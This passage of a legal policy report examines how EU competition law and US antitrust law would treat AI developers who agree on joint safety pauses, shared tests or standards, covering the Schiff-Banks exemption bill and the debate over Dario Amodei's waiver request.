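The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The developers would have to explain how large and likely the benefit is and how the agreement causes it. If they delay their models so that software makers can repair weaknesses, they can count the repairs as a benefit. A lower chance of catastrophe is much harder to verify. Hua and Belfield also point out that cooperation is most likely to bring benefits when companies combine different skills, which a simple pause does not do.

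Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only to the extent that customers in the affected market share them. Suppose an agreed delay costs European customers €300 million, and the lower risk of an accident is worth €900 million to everyone in the EU. If customers receive half of the €900 million, €450 million counts and the agreement passes. If they receive a quarter, only €225 million counts and it fails. Developers of a chatbot that half the population uses therefore have a better argument than developers of a specialised tool with a few hundred customers.

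The restrictions must also be indispensable, which is probably the hardest condition for a joint pause to meet. The developers would have to explain why each could not have waited alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2026. The risk of losing customers during a longer wait might justify a joint pause if all three models were dangerous, but not if B's and C's had passed the test.

Finally, the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. If every leading developer joins the pause, none of them competes to release a better model first, whereas a leading developer that stays out can take the others' customers. Under the 2023 guidelines, companies can meet the condition if they still compete on something important, such as price, and they may eliminate competition for a limited time if it recovers afterwards. The developers would keep selling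 their older models, so a three-month pause might meet the condition. A pause of several years probably would not, because AI models go out of date in months.

### Rules with a legitimate aim

The Court of Justice has held that some rules fall outside Article 101 because they serve a legitimate aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court agreed that this restricted competition, but held that the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect their clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for a steroid challenged the anti-doping rules. The Court rejected their challenge because the rules protected fair competition in sport and the swimmers had not shown that the rules went further than necessary.

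Hua and Belfield mention *Wouters* as a possible way for agreements to fall outside Article 101, but note that the bar's rule in that case had a public character, since Dutch law gave the bar its power to regulate lawyers. No law gives AI developers a similar power over each other. This difference may not rule out the argument, because the sports bodies in *Meca-Medina* were private too. AI safety is also at least as serious an aim as fairness in swimming, which was at stake in that case.

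In *European Superleague Company*, decided in December 2023, the Court narrowed the exception. The company wanted to start a new football league. It challenged rules that let FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, refuse to approve new competitions and punish clubs and players who took part. The Court said that a legitimate aim can take a rule outside Article 101 only if the rule does not restrict competition by object. A month later, in *Em akaunt BG*, the Court applied this to Bulgaria's bar council, which had set minimum fees for lawyers. The fees restricted competition by object, so the council could not rely on *Wouters*, whatever its aim.

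Developers who agreed on a fixed pause would therefore have to rely on Article 101(3), but those who agreed on a shared test could still argue that the test's aim takes it outside Article 101, as long as it goes no further than safety requires.

### Fourteen forms of cooperation

Hua, who is a competition lawyer, and Belfield assessed fourteen forms of cooperation, including information exchange, common standards and lending staff to competitors. One of the riskier is the Assist Clause, their name for the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival that is close to building AGI instead of competing with it.

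OpenAI made the promise alone, so the promise itself falls outside Article 101. But if OpenAI and another developer agreed that both would adopt it, that agreement could break the law immediately, even if neither ever had to keep its promise. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause. This is sound legal advice, but following it makes the clause less useful, since a race is less likely if every leading developer has made the same promise.

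OpenAI could carry out the promise without an agreement if it decided by itself to slow its work or move its researchers to safety. If it worked with the leader, they would be doing joint research, which an EU regulation exempts under certain conditions. If they were improving existing technology, their combined market share could not exceed 25 percent. If they were creating an entirely new market, the exemption would cover the research and the first seven years of sales, whatever their share. Either way, they would lose the exemption if they agreed to limit output or sales.

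Two leading developers would probably exceed the 25 percent limit, since ChatGPT's reported share of spending was above it in 2023. They could still argue that their joint research does not restrict competition. This argument is weakest if each could have built AGI alone, both were close to releasing it, and the remaining competitors were weak.

Hua and Belfield therefore recommend that companies start cooperating as early as possible and leave enough competitors outside the arrangement. They also recommend that the assisting company keep its AI business and move staff from products to safety research. Their advice to start early conflicts with OpenAI's charter, which gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for its promise to assist. By then both companies might be close to a product, which is when cooperation is most likely to raise competition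 concerns.

They also examine the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. As with the Assist Clause, the legal risk can begin as soon as companies agree to be bound. But a company that gives away half its profits above, say, €500 billion can still set its own prices and release dates, so the clause is much less like an output restriction than the Assist Clause is. It could weaken competition a little, because a company that keeps only half of any extra profit has less reason to compete for it. Companies could lower the risk by each making the promise separately to a charity, without discussing its terms with each other.

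The law has changed since 2021. The Commission replaced the research exemption in 2023 but kept the 25 percent limit and the seven-year period. The *Superleague* judgment has made *Wouters* much less useful for defending an agreement to stop competing. However, the Commission has published guidance on sustainability agreements, parts of which could help developers who want to adopt a common standard.

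### The car emissions cartel

The European case with the clearest lesson for agreements on a common safety level concerns diesel cars. Many diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Cleaner exhaust requires more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Between 2009 and 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean their cars' exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The decision did not concern Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests.

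In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for taking part in a cartel with Daimler. Clubic mentions the case in its article on the proposed AI slowdown and puts the total at about a billion dollars. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. An AI developer that made a secret agreement with its rivals could also avoid a fine if it was the first to report the agreement.

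Article 101 forbids agreements that limit technical development, even if the parties don't fix prices or divide up customers. The carmakers had done neither, but they could have competed on cleaner exhaust, and the Commission treated their agreement as a restriction by object. It reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel only for limiting technical development. Now that it has done so, AI developers are unlikely to get the same reduction.

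Several developers might agree that every model must block at least 95 percent of the hacking requests in a shared test. If they also assure each other that nobody will aim higher, they have done much the same as the carmakers. That assurance could break the law even if no statute required them to block any requests, because customers would lose the chance to buy a safer model.

The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, telling them that they could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop software to control the dose. AI developers could similarly agree on a format for incident reports or build testing software together.

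### Guidance on green agreements

Competitors may sometimes agree to stop selling a harmful product. In *CECED* (1999), companies with more than 90 percent of European washing machine sales had agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission exempted the agreement because buyers would save on electricity, and because it estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. An agreement not to sell AI models that fail a safety test would have much the same structure. But nobody can calculate the benefit of keeping a dangerous model off the market as confidently as the Commission could calculate a washing machine's electricity savings.

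The Commission's 2023 guidelines also list conditions under which a sustainability standard is unlikely to break Article 101. All interested competitors must be able to take part in developing the standard, no company can be required to adopt it, and those that do must be free to go further. The companies may share only the confidential information that the standard requires, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality or choice, or the companies' combined market share must not exceed 20 percent. A shared safety test could meet these conditions if it did not keep good models off the market. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but they do not mention AI safety.

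The Commission has applied similar ideas to farming. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes a Commission opinion on a French wine-sector agreement partly aimed at reducing pesticide use. The Commission accepted that consumers would share the environmental gains and that the agreement would not noticeably raise prices. The review describes this as a sign of a more flexible approach to non-economic benefits. The opinion is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat AI safety agreements, because EU law has a special exemption for sustainability agreements in farming.

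Companies with a new kind of competition question can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. In July 2025 it sent such letters to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and to German carmakers that wanted to negotiate technology licences jointly and already had approval from Germany's Bundeskartellamt. According to MLex's *German carmakers cooperation on licensing backed by EU antitrust official*, a Commission official praised the carmakers in March 2026 for consulting agencies around the world and expected further talks with the US Justice Department. A letter does not bind the courts, so customers can still sue.

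Britain's CMA published its own guidance on environmental agreements in October 2023. It is narrower than the Commission's in the aims it covers but more generous about climate change:

| | European Commission | CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Aims covered | Environmental, social and economic | Environmental only |
| Whose benefits count | Customers in the affected market | The same, but all UK consumers for climate agreements |
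| Advice | Informal letters on new questions | Open to any company planning an environmental agreement |
| Fines after favourable advice | Normally none if the company relied on it in good faith | None if the company disclosed the facts and followed the advice |

If the CMA treated AI safety agreements like climate agreements, it could count the benefit to everyone in Britain, including people who never use AI. In the earlier example, this would mean counting the whole 900 million instead of a half or a quarter. The CMA justified its approach by the scale and urgency of climate change, and developers could make the same argument about an AI catastrophe. But the benefits of climate agreements are easier to check, because companies can measure emissions in tonnes and the British government publishes a value for each tonne. A regulator that extended the approach to AI would have to rely much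 more on the developers' own estimates.

### What European authorities have said about AI safety

By late November 2026, neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have published guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, spoke about AI in New York on September 17, five days after Amodei published his essay. Perlman (2026) reports in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that she said competition reduces risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The passage in the European Commission's *Newsroom* is about stopping large technology companies from extending their old dominance into AI. Her view of competition suggests she would want strong evidence before accepting a joint pause.

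Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver in the United States but that "Europe has nobody to ask". This is mostly right, because the Commission stopped granting exemptions on request in 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions. They can still ask the Commission for a guidance letter, but it can refuse.

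The Commission presents its AI Act, which regulates AI systems across the EU, as the way to make models safe. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies must prove their services are safe and that the EU's cybersecurity agency already tests the majority of the most advanced models, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. When asked, he said he was not aware of Anthropic contacting the Commission about slowing down AI development.

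## Exemptions, safe harbours and guidance that could permit cooperation

American developers who want legal protection for safety coordination can ask the antitrust agencies or Congress. Congress can offer more protection because it can take away other people's right to sue, while an agency can only say how it plans to use its own powers.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Can states and private plaintiffs still sue? |
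|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Nobody, but it tells companies what the agency expects to do | Yes |
| Business review letter | Nobody, but it states what the Justice Department intends at the time | Yes |
| Statutory limit on damages | The courts | Yes, but they can recover less |
| Statutory exemption | The courts, in every suit under the laws it covers | Yes, but they lose if the conduct qualifies |
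| Legal duty to stop | The developers | Not over obeying the law, but yes over an agreement that goes further |

Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive when a state or a private plaintiff sues, so a favourable statement has some value in those cases too. But an agency cannot create a new exemption. In its January 2025 statement on workers who organise, for example, the FTC could only interpret an exemption that Congress had already passed.

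Developers may not need a new exemption, safe harbour or guidance for much of the cooperation they want. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is true of sharing warnings and running tests, but less true of a joint pause.

### Tools that already exist

In April 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. The agencies thought companies were unlikely to harm competition by exchanging technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it. They relied partly on a business review letter from 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted electricity companies to warn each other about attacks. The institute had promised to keep prices, purchases and future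 products out of the discussions. AI developers could make the same promise and still tell each other about a way around their models' safeguards, but agreeing on a pause would break the promise because it would be an agreement about future products.

Congress turned part of this policy into law a year later. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, defences against it, or help in preventing or investigating it. Because this exemption is written into law, it also applies in suits by private plaintiffs, but it covers only cybersecurity. It would cover one developer warning another about hackers stealing model weights, but not a warning that both companies' models could help someone make a biological weapon. Congress has kept the act in force through short extensions, the latest of which ends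 on December 11, 2026. Unless Congress extends it again, companies will lose the exemption for anything they share after that date.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which dates from 1984, lowers the antitrust risk for competitors who do research, testing or production together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who sues them over the venture can recover only actual damages, rather than triple damages. The act also limits claims under similar state laws.

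Felstead thinks the NCRPA would probably cover developers who jointly design and run attacks on their own models, or who exchange technical benchmarks. But the act guarantees the rule of reason only to companies that are making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation might not qualify. It protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, as a joint delay does. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the act as only partial protection.

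Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) to cover some pauses in AI development. Developers would have to agree on the pause through a transparent, reviewable process, for a limited time, and in response to a narrowly defined danger such as a newly discovered vulnerability. The amendment would remove the threat of per se illegality and, for developers who gave notice, of triple damages. It would not make the pause legal, because developers would still have to win under the rule of reason. The act tells courts to consider factors "affecting competition", and a judge who followed National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States might still refuse to count safety in the pause's favour.

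Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President consult companies and approve a voluntary agreement between them that helps the national defence. The Attorney General must first find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust suits, including those under similar state laws, if they prove that they were following the agreement. The government used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies.

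Delaying models that can attack military networks or power stations could plausibly count as national defence. But developers could not claim section 708's antitrust defence for a pact they made on their own, so the government would have to want the delay. Felstead mentions section 708 only as a subject for further research, along with Australia's procedure for exempting whole classes of agreement.

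A business review letter protects companies less, but they can get one quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In April the department told five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government on supplying protective equipment. In July it gave Eli Lilly and five other drug companies a similar answer about sharing information on their capacity to make antibody treatments. These letters are weak precedents for an agreement among AI developers to limit what they release, because all the companies involved were trying to increase supply.

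The department can also answer that it will sue, or refuse to say what it will do. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked because a refusal would leave them more uncertain and more afraid of investigation. He suggests that the department invite them to apply. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, came close to doing so on September 17, 2026, when he said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

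Soon afterwards, the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for something larger, a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Koenig (2026), who reported the request on October 7 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

From 2000 until December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally not challenge. One zone covered competitors whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place.

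The research zone might have protected a collaboration between two of the five leading American developers, since three others would have remained outside, but not one among three developers, which would have left only two. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so neither would have protected a fixed joint pause.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. Felstead wants new ones with a safe harbour for joint AI safety research, or at least a statement that the agencies will judge such research under the rule of reason. He would also accept a shorter policy statement like the one from 2014. He saw some chance of this because the two FTC commissioners who had opposed the withdrawal were later in the majority.

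In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. Two months later Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he was open to "nuanced new approaches" but would keep watching AI companies for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity statement for AI.

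Neither new collaboration guidelines nor an updated cybersecurity statement appears to have come out by early December. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby behind *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking its contributors whether developers who slow down together need special protection.

On December 3, the Justice Department published guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and that the department asks companies to be ready to explain how they track risks and respond to incidents. The guidance concerns how a company controls its own AI, so it is little help to rivals who want to know what they may agree on.

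### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

In July 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) in the U.S. Senate. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

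The Senate bill resembles a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead thought had considerable merit. The draft covered only the exchange of information and assistance, while the bill also covers agreements to delay or limit AI.

**Covered risks.** The bill applies to the potential for AI to do any of these things:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed or used by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
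- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to endanger security or public health
- substantially weaken the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor it, contain it or switch it off
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of the harms above
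- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The list includes distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together in April 2026 to stop Chinese companies from copying their models this way. But the list leaves out much of what people call AI safety, including bias, fraud and harm to children who use chatbots, so developers who delayed a model because it made users emotionally dependent would get no protection.

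Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without telling the government. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. For example, if a rival's warning revealed a delay to its next model, the recipient would have to keep that from its sales team.

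**Agreements to delay or limit AI.** Companies may also agree to limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. An agreement to test less can be worth protecting because tests can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Before they start, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need his approval. Unlike the rules for large mergers, the bill sets no waiting period, so developers could begin the delay the same day they send the notice. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require an independent test.

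The companies' exclusive purpose must be to reduce the risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action may serve another purpose. A commercial benefit doesn't necessarily disqualify a company, since it can benefit from an action without that being its purpose. A developer that joined a delay could still qualify if it earned a little more from its old model in the meantime, but probably not if it joined because its own new model was behind schedule.

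The bill's exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies must show that it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the exemption covers. A plaintiff can start a suit without disproving the exemption, and a court will often need to see internal documents before it can decide whether the exemption applies. The bill would reduce the developers' chance of losing more than it would reduce the cost of being sued.

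The Justice Department must withhold the notices from the public and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Customers and competitors might never learn that an agreement existed. Under the NCRPA, by contrast, the government publishes the names of the companies that file.

**Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove their defence. He can also do so if he shows that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies meant well. If they prove their defence and the delay makes AI safer, he cannot have the agreement stopped on the ground that customers lose money.

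**Price fixing and boycotts.** The part of the bill on information and assistance does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information. The part on delays and limits has no such clause. The sponsors may have left it out because a joint refusal to release a model looks a lot like a boycott, so a ban on boycotts could have defeated the exemption. A court could read the omission as deliberate and allow a boycott if the developers proved that its only purpose was safety.

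Even the bill's provision on sharing information protects more exchanges than the 2015 cybersecurity act does. That act also excludes exchanges of customer lists and of "information regarding future competitive planning" from protection, and the bill omits both exclusions. Developers could therefore share release dates if they had to for security.

**State law.** The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state antitrust laws only as far as they are consistent with federal ones. The bill adds that laws are consistent to the extent that they do not conflict. This should cover a state law that only repeats the Sherman Act, but states would probably argue that it does not cover laws that go further. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California is adding its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, so such arguments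 may become more common. The bill does not cover consumer protection law, so it would not affect the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A fourth developer sues

Suppose Congress had passed the bill, and developers A, B and C each had a model above an agreed threshold for hacking ability. On January 1, 2027, they notify the Justice Department that nobody should release such a model before April 1, so that software makers have 90 days to fix weaknesses that such models could exploit. Developer D also has a model above the threshold but refuses to wait. The other three persuade D's cloud company not to run the model until April 1. D loses $40 million in profit and sues the three developers and the cloud company.

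Without the cloud company's refusal, D would have no case. If A, B and C had only held back their own models, D would have gained customers. The Supreme Court held in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) that companies cannot recover damages from competitors for conspiring to raise prices, because they stand to gain from the higher prices. The same reasoning applies to a delay. If the three had left D alone, a customer would be a more natural plaintiff.

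| Issue | Who must prove it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement injured D | D | The cloud company's refusal and D's lost sales |
| The agreement restrained trade illegally, apart from the exemption | D | The terms of the agreement and their effect on the market |
| The notice came first and covered the restriction | Probably the defendants | A copy of the notice |
| The defendants acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk | The defendants | Test results, the repair schedule and internal emails |
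| The delay would increase AI security risks overall | The Attorney General, in his own suit for an injunction | Signs that attackers or foreign rivals would benefit |

The defendants should easily show a covered risk, because the models could help someone build an offensive cyber weapon. Their purpose is harder to prove. If the software makers had said that they needed only until March 2, D would ask what the last 30 days were for. An email showing that C's model would not be ready until late March could ruin the defence, because a third of the delay is too large a part to count as insubstantial. The defence would be stronger if the defendants had chosen 90 days before anyone knew how long the repairs would take.

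The outcome could also depend on the wording of the notice. If it mentioned only the developers' own models, the exemption would probably not cover the arrangement with the cloud company. If it mentioned D's model, the defendants could argue that the bill protects limits on "artificial intelligence" without specifying whose. D would call the arrangement a boycott, but the clause on boycotts would not apply. The defendants would still have to prove that they went to the cloud company only to reduce the risk, and not to stop a competitor from getting ahead.

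If the defendants prove the exemption, D recovers nothing under the laws the exemption covers. If they fail and D proves the rest of its case, D recovers $120 million plus legal fees. Giving notice would reduce the award under the NCRPA, but it does not do so here.

The Attorney General could still intervene even if the defendants had a good defence. He might argue that banks and hospitals needed the new models to find their own weaknesses, or that a Chinese developer was about to release a similar one. D could use the same facts to question the defendants' motives, but it could not win just by showing that the delay was a mistake.

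### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress has to pass the annual defence policy bill, which makes it a good vehicle for measures that Congress might otherwise ignore. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in the year. The headline uses only the word "sought", which suggests that the exemption got into a draft but did not become a settled part of the bill.

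By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In late November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that lawmakers hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year and that both parties wanted to use it to restrict chip exports. It is unclear whether the final text will contain an antitrust exemption.

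If it does not, S. 5105 will expire with the current Congress in early January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Schiff would then be in the majority. That would help him get a hearing, but the new leaders have not yet decided how Congress will handle AI legislation.

### A legal duty to stop

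Congress could also order developers to wait, in which case they would not need to agree with each other to do so. Obeying such a law would not violate antitrust law.

In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords challenged a Californian city's rent controls as price fixing. The Supreme Court held that there was no agreement for section 1 of the Sherman Act to forbid, because the city had set the limits alone and the landlords only obeyed them. The result could be different if a law let competitors choose the restriction. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court struck down a state system in which wine producers set the prices that wholesalers had to charge, because the state enforced those prices without reviewing them.

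Congress can avoid this problem by changing federal antitrust law, but a state cannot. If California wanted a pause, it would be safer to set the threshold and length itself than to let developers negotiate them.

Amodei moved towards supporting a legal duty in a second essay on November 30, 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases, and wrote that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

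Unlike the delays discussed so far, his pause would not by itself keep a product from customers. A developer could sell a model the day it was finished but would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. The pause would slow the next generation of models without requiring any company to tell its rivals when that generation was due.

A duty would also bind developer D. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, A, B and C can agree to wait, but they cannot make D join them, so they might be tempted to go to D's cloud company. Because a duty requires no agreement, Article 101 would have nothing to prohibit in Europe either.

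Congress would still have to define the danger, choose the threshold and pay people to check it. The draft FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would set a federal minimum for safeguards on powerful models. This would give developers a common rule without their having to negotiate one, though it would not be a duty to pause. They would face antitrust risk again only if they agreed to do more than the law required, such as extending a 60-day wait to 90 days.

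## Whether an exemption would serve safety or protect incumbents

Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver eleven weeks before he proposed a legal duty to wait. The waiver would have left more of the decisions to developers than the legal duty would. Many who responded to him thought the waiver would help the largest AI companies more than it would improve safety.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and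 to spend that time on alignment.

The antitrust request belongs to the second step, parts of which Amodei called "legally challenging". Holland & Knight report that a footnote mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The Indian Express quotes him as writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The scope of such a waiver is unclear. A waiver for conversations alone would let three developers compare test results, and perhaps release dates, without breaking the law. It would not protect an agreement to hold their models back until April 1. Miller reads the request as covering discussion of joint limits on the pace of development. According to Koenig, AI companies had by October 7 asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. People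 who argue about "the waiver" therefore often mean different things by it.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already talking and were working on an industry standards body. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety.

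By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the second step as a job for democratic governments and industry together. He wanted the law to require audits and embedded evaluators.

The case for an exemption rests on four premises:

1. Antitrust law forbids or deters cooperation that would make AI safer.
2. Guidance from the agencies cannot fix this, because states and private plaintiffs can still sue.
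3. Congress can write an exemption that covers safety work without covering ordinary collusion.
4. The companies that use it will make AI safer, and will not just protect their own position.

### Whether the law stops useful cooperation

Felstead thinks the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. Schnabel and Crane support the Schiff-Banks bill for much the same reason.

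Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq. Lina Khan said that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

Kanter is mostly right about warnings and shared tests, and Felstead is right about joint pauses. Khan's answer doesn't address joint pauses, because making a developer liable for defective products doesn't allow it to agree with its rivals to stop work.

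There is little evidence that fear of antitrust law has blocked useful work. Felstead suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their 2025 tests for this reason, but developers have other reasons to hide such models from competitors. The three companies also talked for weeks without a waiver. A developer could make a much stronger case by naming a project that its lawyers had stopped. Still, people who favour strict enforcement accept that uncertainty can do some harm even where the law is lenient. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* supported the government's investigations of AI partnerships and also called on the agencies to clarify what developers may do together on safety.

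David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without anyone's permission. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

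Anthropic has since shown that a company can delay a model on its own. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. But Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

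Sacks also suggested that the two companies could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing with each other not to. An agreement between duopolists not to build a product is the kind that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids, so following his suggestion would require the exemption he opposes.

### Whether guidance is enough

The day after Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department offered to meet developers, four subscribers filed the *Buist* suit over the alleged slowdown. Nothing Woodward could have said at a meeting would have stopped them, so the second premise is correct but limited.

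An exemption might not stop such a suit either, but it would lower the developers' chance of losing.

Suppose that developers run a joint testing programme, and customers claim it cost them $200 million. Defending the case costs $30 million whatever happens, and losing it costs three times the damage. The chances below are invented, but they show how different kinds of protection compare:

| Protection | Chance of losing | Cost of losing | Expected cost, with defence |
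|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $600 million | $150 million |
| Favourable letter that a judge finds persuasive | 10% | $600 million | $90 million |
| Law that limits awards to actual damages | 20% | $200 million | $70 million |
| Letter and limit together | 10% | $200 million | $50 million |
| Exemption | 2% | $600 million | $42 million |

A letter combined with a limit on damages does almost as well as an exemption here, and customers keep their right to sue. The combination would not work as well for a joint pause. If developers had an 80 percent chance of losing, they would expect to pay $510 million without protection and $190 million with the limit. They would also be unlikely to get a favourable letter, and a court could still order them to end the pause. So the second premise is much stronger for a pause than for anything else developers want to do together.

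Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of specialists whether existing law can handle an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. By the Chamber's account, most opposed a formal exemption and many would welcome guidance. One asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe.

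One respondent objected to the idea that safety could excuse a loss of competition. Citing the *Professional Engineers* case, the respondent argued that agencies have no expertise in weighing competition against other goods, and that if they did it for safety, they would soon have to do it for other causes. The respondent still preferred guidance to a statute, because an agency can withdraw guidance that stops being useful.

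The survey deserves only modest weight. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel itself, quotes seven answers, names nobody, and does not say how many people held each view. The survey's second option was that "an exemption or guidance is needed", so choosing it did not show whether a person wanted an exemption or guidance.

### Whether an exemption would stay narrow

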